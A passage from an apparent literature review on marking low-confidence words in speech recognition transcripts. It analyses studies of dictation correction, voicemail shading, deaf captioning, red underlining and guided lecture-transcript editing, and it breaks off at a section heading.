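These totals exclude the pen strokes that participants often needed to delete a word or place the cursor. Participants still spent most of the time writing, speaking, waiting and trying again.

The researchers did not measure separately how long participants took to find errors. Suppose it was 2 of the 12.5 seconds per word. It may well have been less, since there was an error in every four or five words of a sentence the participant had just read aloud. If highlighting halved the finding time, the total would fall to 11.5 seconds, or 5.2 words per minute. That gain of 0.4 is far below the 1.2 needed for a significant result, which would have required saving 2.5 seconds per word. Even eliminating the finding time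 would raise the speed only to about 5.7 words per minute, still too small a gain to be significant.

The same halving of the time spent finding an error would be easy to see if repairs were quick. If finding took 2 seconds and repair took 1, the total would fall by a third, from 3 seconds to 2. The automatic repairs in Vertanen and Kristensson's later experiment were quick.

Slow repair can also produce a difference unrelated to the marks. A handwriting attempt took nearly 8 seconds, so one more failed attempt for every four corrected words would add about 2 seconds per word, which is the entire difference between the two conditions. Participants also chose their own repair methods, and someone who happened to respeak more often while the highlighting was on would have been slower for that reason.

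Suhm believes the highlighting caused the slowdown. He writes that it increased the overhead time, that participants scanned the entire text anyway because they could not trust the marks, and that incorrect marks confused them. This explanation is reasonable, but he does not give separate overhead times for the two conditions. False marks alone would probably not account for the whole slowdown. The worst row of the classification table has 110 false marks for 170 errors, which would add about 0.6 seconds per corrected word at the one second per false mark estimated for MEDLINE.

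We can therefore conclude little from this result about people who correct long transcripts with a keyboard. Suhm and Myers did not report results for highlighting with keyboard correction, where repairs were faster and time saved in finding errors would have been easier to detect. Practice also shortens repairs. An experienced user corrected 6.8 words per minute with speech and pen, or one every 8.8 seconds. In a transcript with one error in every 20 or 50 words, people spend much more of their time looking for errors, so good marks could save more.

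### Errors that participants left in the text

The 2001 article does not report how many errors remained after correction. Suhm's dissertation reports that the finished text was 99% accurate when participants corrected it by speech and pen, and 97 to 98% accurate when they used the keyboard. The differences were not significant. The dissertation does not show whether highlighting affected accuracy, because it gives no separate figures for text with and without highlighting, or for marked and unmarked errors.

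By his other figures, the recogniser made 593 errors at 77% word accuracy in the speech-and-pen condition and 739 errors at 78% in the highlighting condition, so participants must have dictated about 5,900 words in the two conditions together. If 1% of those words were still wrong at the end, about 60 of the 1,332 errors remained, and participants had corrected roughly 95%.

Highlighting cannot have made these participants very careless. Even if all 60 remaining errors were in the highlighted text, they would have corrected about nine in ten of the errors there. The published figures would not show whether they missed unmarked errors more often than marked ones.

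The study also doesn't show that highlighting is safe in ordinary use. These participants had just read the sentences aloud, had only a line or two to check, and knew they had to check all of it. Someone correcting an hour of transcript has a much stronger reason to trust the marks and skim the rest.

### Moving through the text by voice

The "Select Next Error" button used confidence scores to navigate to errors as well as detect them. This helped little on a touch screen, because participants could tap the word they wanted. For people who dictate without using their hands, getting to an error is a large part of the work. Sears, Feng and colleagues, in *Hands-free, speech-based navigation during dictation*, cite a study in which users spent 66% of their time on correction. Those users spent a third of their time moving from one place in the text to another.

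Feng and Sears (2004), in *Using confidence scores to improve hands-free speech based navigation in continuous dictation*, applied the scores to this problem. If the cursor can jump between doubtful words, one spoken command can move it more than a single word. The scores can be less accurate for navigation than for detection, because the user has already noticed the error. If the recogniser gave that error a high score, the user needs a few more commands to reach it but does not overlook it.

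The threshold still affects how quickly the user can reach an error. If the doubtful words were evenly spaced and the threshold made every twentieth word a stopping point, the user could reach the 60th word in three commands, but an error could be up to ten words from the nearest stop. If every fourth word were a stopping point, an error would be at most two words from a stop, but reaching the 60th word would take about 15 commands. The best threshold for navigation depends on how far apart the errors are and how reliably the system recognises the commands, so it may not be the one that classifies the most words correctly.

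## Shaded voicemail transcripts and captions: SCANMail and the reader studies

Suhm's participants had to correct every error in what they had dictated, but people reading voicemail transcripts or meeting captions usually just want to know what the speaker said. Researchers have marked doubtful words for these readers too, though the marks have a different use when the reader doesn't plan to correct anything. The studies with readers found no clear gain in comprehension, and deaf and hard-of-hearing people mostly preferred captions without marks.

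### Reading voicemail instead of playing it

SCANMail was an experimental voicemail system at AT&T Labs. It transcribed each message with a speech recogniser and displayed the text in a window much like an email program's. *SCANMail* (Whittaker, Hirschberg and colleagues, 2002) reports that the transcripts had a word accuracy of 76%. Clicking on a paragraph, or selecting a few words, played the matching part of the recording, so users could read for the gist and listen only where the text was unclear or important.

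In an eight-week trial with 18 people, users never played the message on 24% of the occasions when they opened a transcript. When they did play a message, they played only part of it 52% of the time, and 57% of all playbacks began with a click on the transcript.

Reading without listening is quick, but a reader can easily mistake a plausible wrong word for the right one. In a separate laboratory test with eight people, some participants did not consider that the recogniser might have got a word they were searching for wrong. Those who spent a long time scrolling through poor transcripts tended to do worse on their tasks. Whittaker and colleagues suggested showing low-confidence words in gray, so that readers would treat them with caution, and letting people edit the transcripts.

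### The two editors

In *Error correction of voicemail transcripts in SCANMail*, Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) tested editing by choosing replacement words from a "grammar-assisted menu" and by typing over the error.

Two of these researchers had just applied for a patent on an editor of the same kind, though the version in the study may have differed in its details. *Error Correction In Automatic Speech Recognition Transcripts* (Amento, Isenhour and Stead, 2007) describes an editor that shows words with a confidence score below 0.93 in gray and the rest in black. The scores are posterior probabilities from a confusion network. If the user rests the pointer on a gray word for about four seconds, a menu lists perhaps ten competing words from the same network, most likely first. The user can pick one, ask for more, delete the word or type another. To replace a whole phrase, the user selects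 it and types the new text in a box. The user can also select any part of the transcript and hear it.

The patent application illustrates this with a message from a fitness centre. The caller says that "the pool is open Saturday", and the recogniser transcribes "pool" as "paul". Later, "located at the corner" becomes "looking at it's a quarter". Both errors are in gray. Someone who opens the menu on "paul" and sees "pool" in the list can probably choose it without playing the message.

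This may explain why people played less audio and concentrated on important words when they used the menu, which is the main result Burke and colleagues report in their abstract. They recommend the menu for mobile devices, where typing is awkward and people may not want others to hear their messages.

Participants' attention to important words also suggests that they were not trying to produce a perfect transcript. A club member who wants to swim needs the word "pool" but probably knows where the building is, and can leave "looking at it's a quarter" uncorrected. A correction rate that counts all errors equally would underrate this kind of editing.

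### Whether the shading helped

The claims about shading in the 2006 study come from its abstract and two later papers, and they conflict. Burke and colleagues write in the abstract that shading "may be more helpful than previously reported", presumably referring to the disappointing result of Suhm and colleagues. Kuhn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that marking doubtful words could slightly improve accuracy but left editing speed unchanged. Vertanen and Kristensson object that Burke and colleagues never treated shading as an independent variable, meaning that they did not compare people's editing with and without it.

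If Vertanen and Kristensson are right, the study compared a menu with typing, so it cannot show that shading changed accuracy or speed. The researchers could have compared gray words with black words in the same transcripts, and a higher correction rate for the gray errors might look like a slight gain in accuracy, though low-scoring errors may be easier to spot even without shading. If the menu opened only on gray words, as in one version in the patent application, people would also have had a practical reason to correct those words first.

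Vertanen and Kristensson's account is more credible on this point because they were describing the study's design, and the distinction mattered to their own experiment, which compared text with and without marks. Kuhn and colleagues mention the result in half a sentence of a literature review. They also credit Burke and colleagues with the hypothesis that more accurate scores could make such marking practical, which fits a study that found hints of a benefit but did not measure it. None of the three accounts quantifies the effect. The 2006 study is therefore a reason to test shading in voicemail, but the slight gain in accuracy should not count as an experimental finding.

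### Skipping a doubtful word or going to it

According to Vertanen and Kristensson, SCANMail shaded low-confidence words so that people could ignore them and read a message quickly. Their own underlining was meant to do the opposite and draw attention to likely errors. Burke's participants both read and edited, so they had reason to skip gray words when reading and to stop at them when editing.

The harm from a false mark depends on whether a person is correcting the transcript or only reading it. A corrector loses perhaps a second checking a word that turns out to be right, while a reader who skips the word misses a correct piece of the message.

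Readers who skip marked words therefore need a stricter threshold than correctors do. In the invented 1,000-word transcript from the first section, a reader who skips the words marked under the strict threshold avoids 28 wrong words but misses 12 right ones. Under the loose threshold, the same reader avoids 60 wrong words but misses 90 right ones, which is worthwhile only if wrong words do much more harm than missing ones. For a corrector, the loose threshold adds 110 marks, 32 of them on errors. Checking all 110 at a second each takes less than two minutes, not counting repairs.

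By this reasoning, the patent application's threshold of 0.93 suits correctors better than readers. If the scores were accurate, a gray word with a score of 0.9 would be right nine times out of ten, so a reader should not ignore it. Posterior probabilities tend to be too high, so the real figure would be lower, but many gray words would still be correct.

SCANMail users could also click on a gray word to hear it, which is sensible when the word matters, as with a digit in a telephone number. Whittaker and colleagues' advice to treat gray words "with caution" allows for this check, unlike a rule of ignoring them.

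The mark's appearance also affects whether readers notice a doubtful word. Gray letters are easy to skip because they stand out less than the black ones around them, while a red underline draws attention to a word. Amento and colleagues list bold, blinking and highlighted letters as possible substitutes for gray. These might work for a corrector, but a blinking word would be hard to read past.

### Comprehension of shaded transcripts

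A 2004 study at the MIT Media Lab, *Improving Speech Playback Using Time-Compression and Speech Recognition* by Vemuri, DeCamp and colleagues, compared shaded and unshaded text for people who were listening as well as reading. It tested whether a faulty transcript helps people follow sped-up speech. Each of 34 participants heard 38 clips from conference talks, about 20 seconds long at normal speed. The first clips played at normal speed and the last at 3.5 times that speed. A transcript was on the screen during each clip and disappeared before the participant answered questions about simple facts in the clip.

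The text was white on black, and the shaded version dimmed words with lower scores. The score came from IBM's ViaVoice recogniser and measured how well the sound matched the word. IBM warns in its documentation that this is not a confidence score, but the score closely tracked the share of words that were right. The transcripts were very poor, with WER averaging 42% and ranging from 16% to 67%.

The software randomly chose one of five kinds of transcript for each clip. The table gives the share of questions participants answered correctly. The first column of figures is from Vemuri and colleagues, and the other two are averages of the results they give for each speed.

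| Transcript on the screen | All speeds | Up to 2.25 times normal | 2.5 times and faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect transcript, made by a person | 68% | 80% | 57% |
| Recogniser's transcript, shaded | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| Recogniser's transcript, unshaded | 57% | 71% | 46% |
| Recogniser's transcript of different audio | 48% | 76% | 23% |
| No transcript | 47% | 71% | 27% |

Participants scored 5 percentage points higher with shading than without it. With about 258 answers for each kind of transcript, chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size. A rough 95% interval runs from about 3 points worse with shading to 13 points better, though accounting for each person having answered many questions would change it somewhat. Vertanen and Kristensson describe the result as no difference in comprehension.

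The advantage of shading grows to 11 points at the slower speeds, but this may not be an effect of shading. At those speeds people also did slightly better with the shaded transcript than with the perfect one, and better with a transcript of the wrong audio than with an unshaded transcript of the right audio. Neither result would probably hold up in a larger study. The differences between clips and people were evidently big enough to hide an effect of shading or create a false one.

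The experiment does not rule out a useful gain of 5 points from shading, which would be almost half of the gap between the unshaded transcript and a perfect one. Detecting a gain of that size reliably would take several times as many answers. An earlier phase of the experiment cannot isolate the effect of shading because it included no unshaded recogniser transcript. Participants tolerated faster speech with a shaded transcript than with none, which shows that having the text helped but not whether shading it did.

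### Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers

Deaf readers of live captions usually cannot replay a doubtful word to check it. They can guess from the context or ask the speaker to repeat it, while new captions keep arriving.

Berke, Kafle and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology studied whether marks help in this situation. Their 2017 paper, *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings*, describes a pilot with 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing students and 11 hearing students, who watched videos of an actor playing a colleague in a business meeting. The researchers divided the meeting into 12 passages, gave each a different style of marking, then asked which styles the students preferred and tested what they had understood. They found no significant differences. Each student saw a style for only one short passage, so the pilot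 could have detected only large effects.

For the main study in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017), Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth reduced the 12 styles to four and recruited 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. The captions had an average WER of 23.2%. One style was plain text, and the other three marked uncertain words with italics, underlining or bold yellow text.

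Many participants liked the idea of seeing the recogniser's confidence, but after trying it they preferred plain captions. The preference was significant against italics (p = 0.023), underlining (p = 0.0009) and bold yellow (p = 0.0003). When participants ranked all four styles, 86.4% put plain text first. Kuhn and colleagues summarise this more mildly, writing that "some" participants preferred no markup after using it.

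Participants most often complained that the marks were distracting, because they were already dividing their attention between the captions and the person speaking. They also thought the marked captions were less accurate than the plain ones, although the error rates were the same. Some said the marks made them more aware of errors. That was the purpose of the marks, but it may well also explain why the captions seemed less accurate.

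These results are strong evidence of what people like on first use but weaker evidence of what would help them, because the main study asked for opinions and did not test comprehension. Familiarity also favored plain captions. Thirteen participants objected to styles unlike the television captions they knew, and people might mind the marks less after a few weeks.

The choice of styles probably also made the results less favorable to marking. Underlining and bold yellow make the least reliable words the most noticeable on the screen, which helps a corrector but not a reader looking for words to trust. The pilot had included styles that marked the high-confidence words and one that removed the low-confidence ones, but none of these was among the final four.

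Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Piquard-Kipffer and colleagues in which marking the words that were probably right improved readers' confidence and comprehension, though other researchers found no significant benefit from colour-coded text. Most words in a usable caption are right, so marking every correct word would highlight most of the line. Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth, whom Kuhn and colleagues also cite, found in 2019 that deaf and hard-of-hearing readers favoured highlighting only 5 to 15% of the words, chosen for their importance. To keep within that range, a caption system would have to estimate which words are important as well as which are probably right.

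## Red underlining and missed errors: Vertanen and Kristensson

In an experiment that Vertanen and Kristensson published in 2008, participants had to find every error in text they had just dictated, whereas people who read captions or voicemail can often let a doubtful word pass. Half of the time, the doubtful words were underlined in red. The underlining made no clear difference to participants' speed or to the share of errors they found, but with it they seemed to find more of the visibly underlined errors and fewer of the others. The evidence for the increase is strong, but the evidence for the decrease is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

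### Finding errors without repairing them

The 16 participants were volunteers from a university campus, aged 22 to 33. Each worked both with and without underlining, and the researchers varied which came first. In each condition, participants dictated 20 newspaper paragraphs of one or two sentences, averaging about 20 words.

Each participant read aloud a paragraph shown on the screen. When they pressed a button to begin correcting, the software replaced the original with the recogniser's version, so they had to judge the text from memory and from whether it made sense. The researchers asked them to click on all the errors quickly and accurately.

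When a participant clicked a wrong word, the software corrected it at once, because it had the text of the paragraph the participant had read. Clicking a correct word changed nothing, but the software recorded the click. Instant repairs avoided the slow corrections that made the results of Suhm and colleagues so hard to interpret. Timing the repairs separately would not have worked as well, because someone may notice another error while retyping a word. The software used the original text only for repairs and based the underlining entirely on the recogniser's scores.

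With automatic repair, nobody can get a correction wrong or damage a correct word. The correction rate in this experiment is therefore the share of errors that people found, and it would probably be lower if they had to type the corrections.

The researchers wanted an error rate that a new user of dictation software might encounter. In his dissertation, *Efficient Correction Interfaces for Speech Recognition*, Vertanen (2009) reports testing the commercial program Dragon on recordings of 24 novices and getting a WER of 7.9%. The research recogniser used in the experiment had a similar WER of 8.5%, helped by a small vocabulary of 5,000 words and about ten minutes of training on each participant's voice. Individual participants' error rates ranged from 4.2% to 15.9%. On average, 20 paragraphs of 20 words each contained about 34 errors, or one or two per paragraph.

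### Underlines and gaps

The confidence scores were posterior probabilities from a confusion network. The interface drew a line three pixels thick under each word and calculated its colour from the score *c*, which runs from 0 to 1:

(red, green, blue) = (1, *c*, *c*)

A score of 0 gives a pure red underline, and a score of 1 gives a white one, which is invisible on a white background. In the nurse example from the first section, "Sunday" scored 0.55 and would have a clear pink-red underline, while "call" scored 0.93 and would appear to have no underline.

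Missing words needed a different treatment, since there is nothing to underline. Where the recogniser's best guess was that the speaker had said no word, the interface left an underlined gap whose width depended on the score for "no word":

width in pixels = 1 + 15 × (1 − *c*)

In the nurse example, where "no word" scored 0.58, the missing "me" would produce a gap of about seven pixels. The gap widened as the "no word" score fell, so the most likely omissions were the easiest to notice and click on.

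The gaps don't seem to have helped. Participants found 73% of the missing words both with and without underlining. However, only 19% of the errors were missing words, so each participant had about six in each condition, and a benefit of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Wrong words made up 68% of the errors. Participants found 81% of them without underlining and 85% with it, but the difference was not significant. The rate for extra words hardly changed.

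### What changed and what did not

The table gives the main results with their published p-values. The ranges in the fourth column are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published test statistics.

| | Without underlining | With underlining | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per paragraph | 9.0 s | 9.7 s | +0.7 s (−0.9 to +2.3) | .37 |
| Correction rate, all errors | 81% | 84% | +3 points (−4 to +10) | .39 |
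| Correction rate, errors scoring 0.9 or less | 81% | 92% | +11 points (+5 to +17) | .001 |
| Correction rate, errors scoring above 0.9 | 82% | 71% | −11 points (−24 to +2) | .085 |

The time includes reading, deciding and clicking. Vertanen found that checking a paragraph with no errors took about 0.25 seconds per word, and that a word error rate of 10% roughly doubled this. In a 20-word paragraph, two errors therefore added about five seconds, even though the participant didn't have to type anything. Good marks could have shortened that time.

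One reason they did not may be the number of false marks. By the published figures, about 8% of words were correct but visibly underlined, so a typical paragraph had one or two false marks and only about one marked error. If each false mark added about a second, as in the rough estimate for MEDLINE, the false marks could have taken as much time as the true ones saved.

Vertanen mentions one experiment, by Endo and colleagues, in which marks did speed up correction. The gain was 13%, well below the 46% their mathematical model had predicted. Participants worked on simulated errors and had to correct every one, so they could not save time by overlooking any. Vertanen notes that the study did not report whether the gain was statistically significant.

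Participants in the 2008 experiment did not click on underlined words indiscriminately. They made fewer mistaken clicks with underlining than without it (0.20 per paragraph against 0.27), though the difference was not significant. 69% preferred the underlined version, unlike the deaf and hard-of-hearing readers who preferred plain captions. Vertanen warns against giving this preference much weight, because people may be reluctant to criticise a system in front of the person who built it, or may wrongly believe that the underlining made them more accurate.

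### Splitting the errors at 0.9

Vertanen and Kristensson found that the underlining had no overall effect, and they did the analysis in the bottom two rows of the table to find out why. They judged that the line was almost imperceptible when a word scored above 0.9, so they counted errors above that score as unmarked and the rest as marked.

For comparison, they split the errors in the plain text at the same score. People found 81% of the low-scoring errors and 82% of the high-scoring ones, so neither kind was noticeably harder to spot. With underlining, people found 92% of the low-scoring errors and 71% of the high-scoring ones.

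The gain on marked errors is convincing, with a p-value of .002 even after doubling it to allow for two tests. The loss on unmarked errors is just as large but did not reach the usual .05 level, and doubling its p-value gives .17. Vertanen and Kristensson report in their results that the loss was not significant, but their abstract leaves this out and states that errors without underlining "were discovered less often". They use "significantly" only for the gain, a distinction that is easy to overlook. Kuhn and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that marks drew people's attention both towards errors and away from them.

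The researchers had a sensible reason for dividing the errors at 0.9, but visibility is a matter of judgement, and they chose the division after seeing the overall result. A division at 0.85 or 0.95 might have produced a larger or smaller loss. They also do not report the correction rate for each shade of red, which would have helped show whether a faint line was enough to attract attention or whether most of the gain came from vivid ones.

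### When marks do more good than harm

The formula in the first section can be solved for the recall at which the gain on marked errors and the loss on unmarked ones cancel out. Let *r* be the recall of the marks, *g* the gain and *l* the loss. Then

change in the overall correction rate = *rg* − (1 − *r*)*l*

The marks break even when the two terms are equal:

*rg* = (1 − *r*)*l*

*r*(*g* + *l*) = *l*

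*r* = *l* / (*g* + *l*)

In this experiment *g* and *l* were both 11 points, so the break-even recall is 11/22, or 50%. People find more errors in total with marks than without them if the marks cover more than half of the errors, and fewer if they cover less.

Vertanen and Kristensson do not state the recall of their marks, but their averages imply it. With underlining, people found 92% of the marked errors, 71% of the unmarked ones and 84% of all errors:

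84 = 92*r* + 71(1 − *r*), so *r* = 13/21 = 62%

With a recall of 62%, the formula predicts an overall gain of 0.62 × 11 − 0.38 × 11, or about 3 points, which is the difference they observed.

The 62% recall figure is approximate because it is calculated from group averages. Each percentage is an average over 16 people, in which a participant with few errors counts as much as one with many. Rounding alone could put recall anywhere from 57% to 67%. The paper also reports a false-accept rate of 3.4%, which counts errors that had no visible line, and this gives similar estimates of recall. If the rate is a share of all words, then 3.4 of the 8.5 errors in every 100 words were unmarked, and recall was 60%. If it is a share of the unmarked words only, recall was about 65%.

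Vertanen writes at the end of his chapter that the system failed to underline 3% of erroneous words, but he presumably had the 3.4% in mind. He can't have meant a recall of 97%, because participants would then have found about 91% of all errors instead of 84%. His broader remark, that confidence marking "was at a break-even point", fits the estimate better, because 62% is above 50% but not by enough for a study with 16 participants to detect a gain.

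The next table applies the estimates to the 34 errors that an average participant met in each condition.

| | Without underlining | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring errors left in the text (of 21) | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| High-scoring errors left in the text (of 13) | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| All errors left in the text | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Underlining hardly changed the total number of remaining errors, but it raised the share with high scores from a little over a third to more than two thirds. If an editor then makes a second pass and checks only the low-scoring words, they will catch fewer of the remaining errors in text that was first corrected with underlining.

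### How far the 50% can travel

The 50% figure may not be a reliable test for other systems. Kuhn and colleagues measured recall between 36% and 64% for nine current recognisers. If *g* and *l* stayed at 11 points, marks with 36% recall would lower the overall correction rate by about 3 points, and marks with 64% recall would raise it by about 3.

However, the break-even point is only as certain as the gain and the loss. If *g* is 11 points, a true loss of 5 points puts the break-even recall at 31%. A loss of 24 points, at the bottom of the 95% interval, puts it at 69%, which would mean that the marks in this experiment did slight harm. If there was no loss, marks with any recall above zero would help.

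The gain and the loss probably also depend on the quality of the marks. When most marks are false, people may learn to ignore them, which would shrink both *g* and *l* towards zero. Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that this happened in the experiment by Suhm and colleagues, where a WER of 25% led to a lot of highlighting. When the marks are very good, people may notice that unmarked words are nearly always right and check them less, so *l* grows. Marking might still be worthwhile overall. If recall were 90% and the loss on unmarked errors were 30 points, the overall rate would rise by about 7 points. But unmarked errors, only a tenth of the total, would make up about 40% of those left in the text.

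People found 81% of the low-scoring errors without help, so the gain *g* could not exceed 19 points. Underlining achieved 11 of those. Marks can help more when unaided correctors miss more errors, for example because they are tired or the transcript is long.

Moving the threshold would probably change *r*, *g* and *l* together. Vertanen acknowledges that the experiment tested only one setting, and that either more or less underlining might have worked better.

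It is also uncertain whether better marks would bring the large improvement that Vertanen and Kristensson thought likely. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations. One group saw no highlights, two saw highlights from automatic methods, and the fourth saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. These human-made highlights were as close to ideal as the researchers could get, yet their effect differed only modestly from that of the automatic ones, and no kind of highlighting made the translators consistently faster.

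Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with and without highlights and found that the effect depended heavily on the kind of text. With highlights, two thirds of the translators were slower on biomedical texts, some by a factor of two, but two thirds were faster on social media posts, some by a factor of three. Translation differs from transcript correction because translators can reasonably disagree about whether a word needs changing, while a recognition error is simply wrong. Still, differences this large are a reason not to assume that the 11 points found for newspaper dictation apply to other kinds of text.

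### Whether people stopped checking unmarked words

Vertanen and Kristensson call it "plausible" that participants trusted the marks and stopped actively checking the words without them. Part of their argument is flawed. They reason that because the overall rate did not improve, a loss elsewhere must have offset the gain on marked errors. But the overall rate did rise by 3 points, and a non-significant difference is not the same as no difference. If the underlining had raised the rate for marked errors by 11 points and left the rate for unmarked errors unchanged, the overall gain would have been about 7 points, which is within the interval for the overall difference (−4 to +10). Evidence for a loss therefore has to come from the unmarked errors themselves.

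Each participant had only about 13 unmarked errors in each condition, so a loss of 11 points means overlooking one or two more of them. Judging by the variation in the published results, a study would need about 40 participants to have a good chance of detecting a loss of this size.

Vertanen ran into the same difficulty years later. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) had 48 people listen to a computer voice reading back their dictation. When the voice slowed only for doubtful sentences, people judged correctly 85% of the time whether a sentence contained an error, compared with 76% when the voice was always slow and 80% at normal speed. The difference between 85% and 80% was not significant. The researchers also tried to find out whether such cues helped people locate errors within a sentence, but many participants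 had too few errors in each condition for a reliable answer.

Besides chance, another possible explanation is that the unmarked errors in the underlined text were harder to spot than those in the plain text. Dividing both texts at the same score guards against the main risk, that high-scoring errors are harder to spot in general. But the errors still differed, because participants dictated different paragraphs in the two conditions and the recogniser made different mistakes. If the underlined texts happened to contain more unmarked omissions, for example, the correction rate would have fallen without any change in how people read. That could not explain the whole loss, though. In plain text, people found 81% of wrong words and 73% of missing ones, so even a complete switch from wrong words to missing ones would lower the rate by only 8 points. Other differences, such as more confusions between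 "a" and "the", are harder to exclude.

Participants cannot have skipped the unmarked text altogether. About 17 of the 20 words in a typical paragraph had no visible line, and skipping them all would have saved more than four seconds, but participants were no faster. They also found 71% of the unmarked errors, which they could hardly have done without reading the words.

A milder version of the explanation fits the figures well. The fall from 82% to 71% would occur if people read 87% of the unmarked words as carefully as before and skipped the other 13%. At a quarter of a second per word, this would save about 0.6 seconds per paragraph, which is far too little for the experiment to detect, and the false marks could easily have added that much time.

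Participants' comments, though few, suggest the same thing. One person who preferred the underlining said that it "rapidly identified areas that need to be read carefully", which implies reading the rest less carefully. Others reported ignoring the lines. Correction rates for unmarked errors also varied more between people with underlining (a standard deviation of 20 points) than in plain text (11 points). This could be because some participants relied on the marks and others did not, but with so few errors per person, two or three unlucky participants could have had the same effect.

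Stronger support comes from outside speech recognition. Hospitals use software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and psychologists have tested how these marks affect the search for cancers. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained volunteers to look for cancers in real breast images. The volunteers missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the right place, but missed a large proportion when it was wrong. Kunar (2022) summarises these results in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* and adds that misses also increased when a cancer had no mark. An unmarked cancer resembles an unmarked recognition error, and here the researchers had predicted this increase in misses.

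The comparison has limits, since a person can dismiss most of an image at a glance but has to read a sentence to understand it. Still, it makes a real loss in the dictation experiment more likely than it would seem from the p-value of .085 alone. It doesn't show how large any such loss was.

It is also unclear whether people trusted the marks too much or whether the red lines drew their eyes away from other words. If the problem is trust, designers may be able to help by telling people that the marks miss some errors. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild statement about the drawbacks of the marks had no effect on volunteers, but that a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced their reliance on the marks. Suhm and colleagues gave their participants a warning of this kind, but Vertanen and Kristensson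 do not mention one.

If the marks distract people, they could be hidden until the person has read the text once. In Kunar's experiments, volunteers who searched each mammogram before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Letting volunteers choose whether to see the marks worked less well, since they asked for them on only 34% of the images. Even a compulsory first look may be less thorough than unaided work. Kunar cites an eye-movement study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on that first look than people who expected no marks.

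## Correcting only the words the recogniser doubts

Some systems take the decision about how carefully to read the unmarked words away from the corrector. They present only the words or short passages with low confidence scores and keep the rest of the transcript unread. People finish sooner because they check less, but every unmarked error stays in the text. If they correct all the marked errors,

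remaining WER = initial WER × (1 − recall of the marks)

The same limit applied to ISRI's imaginary editor of scanned text. With a recall of 50%, a transcript that starts at 20% WER ends at 10%, however careful the corrector is. Reading the unmarked words helps even when people do it less attentively. Vertanen and Kristensson's participants found 84% of all errors with underlining, but would have found only about 57% if they had looked only at the visibly underlined words.

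A system can get below the limit only if it uses the corrections to recognise the remaining text again. Researchers at the Universitat Politècnica de València tested guided correction with and without this step.

### The lecture trials in Valencia

The university records short video lectures, typically about ten minutes long, and from 2011 to 2014 it led transLectures, a European project to transcribe and translate such videos automatically. Two articles describe how its lecturers corrected the transcripts of their own videos: Valor Miró, Spencer and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating intelligent interfaces for post-editing automatic transcriptions of online video lectures*, and Valor Miró, Silvestre-Cerdà and colleagues (2015), in *Efficiency and usability study of innovative computer-aided transcription strategies for video lecture*. In all, 27 lecturers corrected 86 videos. Each agreed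 to do five, in this order:

- Full post-editing (first video). The lecturer watched the video with the transcript alongside and clicked on a segment to correct it.
- Guided correction (second and third videos). The player presented only the least certain words, usually 10 to 20% of the transcript, beginning with the lowest score. It played each one with a single word of context on either side. Lecturers could change the percentage or switch back to full post-editing.
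- Two-step correction (fourth and fifth videos). The lecturer checked doubtful words in four-word snippets. This step ended after twice the length of the video, after five snippets in a row without a correction, or when the lecturer had checked 20% of the words. The software then adapted the recogniser to the lecturer and transcribed the video again, keeping the corrections. Finally, the lecturer corrected the whole of the new transcript.

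The table leaves out the 22 videos in the second phase whose lecturers switched back to full post-editing.

| | Full post-editing | Guided correction | Two-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturers | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Videos | 20 | 18 | 26 |
| Editing time / video length | 5.4 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| WER before | about 20% | about 20% | 28.4% |
| WER after | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 9.1 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

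A ten-minute lecture therefore took 54 minutes to correct in full and 22 minutes with guidance. In an earlier study at the university, typing a transcript from scratch took 10.1 times the length of the video. Lecturers thus still needed 54% of the typing time for full correction and 22% with guidance, but the conclusion of the 2014 article describes these percentages as time savings.

The table shows zeros because the researchers treated a fully reviewed transcript as correct, so it leaves out any errors that a lecturer overlooked.

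The two articles also differ on the share of errors the guided mode reached. The 2014 article gives about 40%, with one word in ten still wrong afterwards, and the 2015 article gives about half. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 8% would require correcting 60% of the errors.

### Less time, but not clearly more efficient

Valor Miró and colleagues divided the fall in WER by the editing time, measured in multiples of the video's length. Guided correction removed 4.6 percentage points of WER per multiple, and full post-editing removed 3.9 on the 22 videos whose lecturers had switched back to it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.49), and a rough 95% interval runs from 1.3 points worse with guidance to 2.7 points better. On this evidence, guided correction mainly let people stop earlier, but lecturers chose their own mode, so the two sets of videos may have differed in other ways.

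The researchers estimated from the first phase that a correct word took 1.4 seconds to check and a wrong one 4.4 seconds to deal with. Deleting a word took 2.1 seconds, replacing one 4.8 and adding a missing one 5.2. In 100 words with 20 errors, a lecturer would spend about 110 seconds on correct words and 88 on wrong ones. With only 5 errors, the correct words would take 130 of the 152 seconds, so good marks that let the lecturer skip them could save most of the time.

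The guided mode achieved only part of this saving. Lecturers typically checked about 15% of the words but needed about 40% of the time for full editing, so each checked word took roughly 2.7 times as long as the average word in full post-editing. This was partly because more of the checked words were wrong. If the initial WER was 15% and the marks covered 40% of the errors, six of every 15 checked words needed correction. By the researchers' estimates of time per word, that would make a checked word take only 1.4 times as long. Lecturers probably spent the rest of the extra time jumping between isolated words, replaying the audio and working out what the sentence was about.

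Lecturers' main objection was that the guided mode could not give them a perfect transcript, which they said they valued more than the time saved. Eleven of the 23 who took part in that phase never used it for a complete video. They also disliked the interface, which did not let them edit text outside the boxes or go back to an earlier word. They suggested showing the doubtful words in red during full post-editing, which is ordinary confidence marking.

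### What the second transcription added

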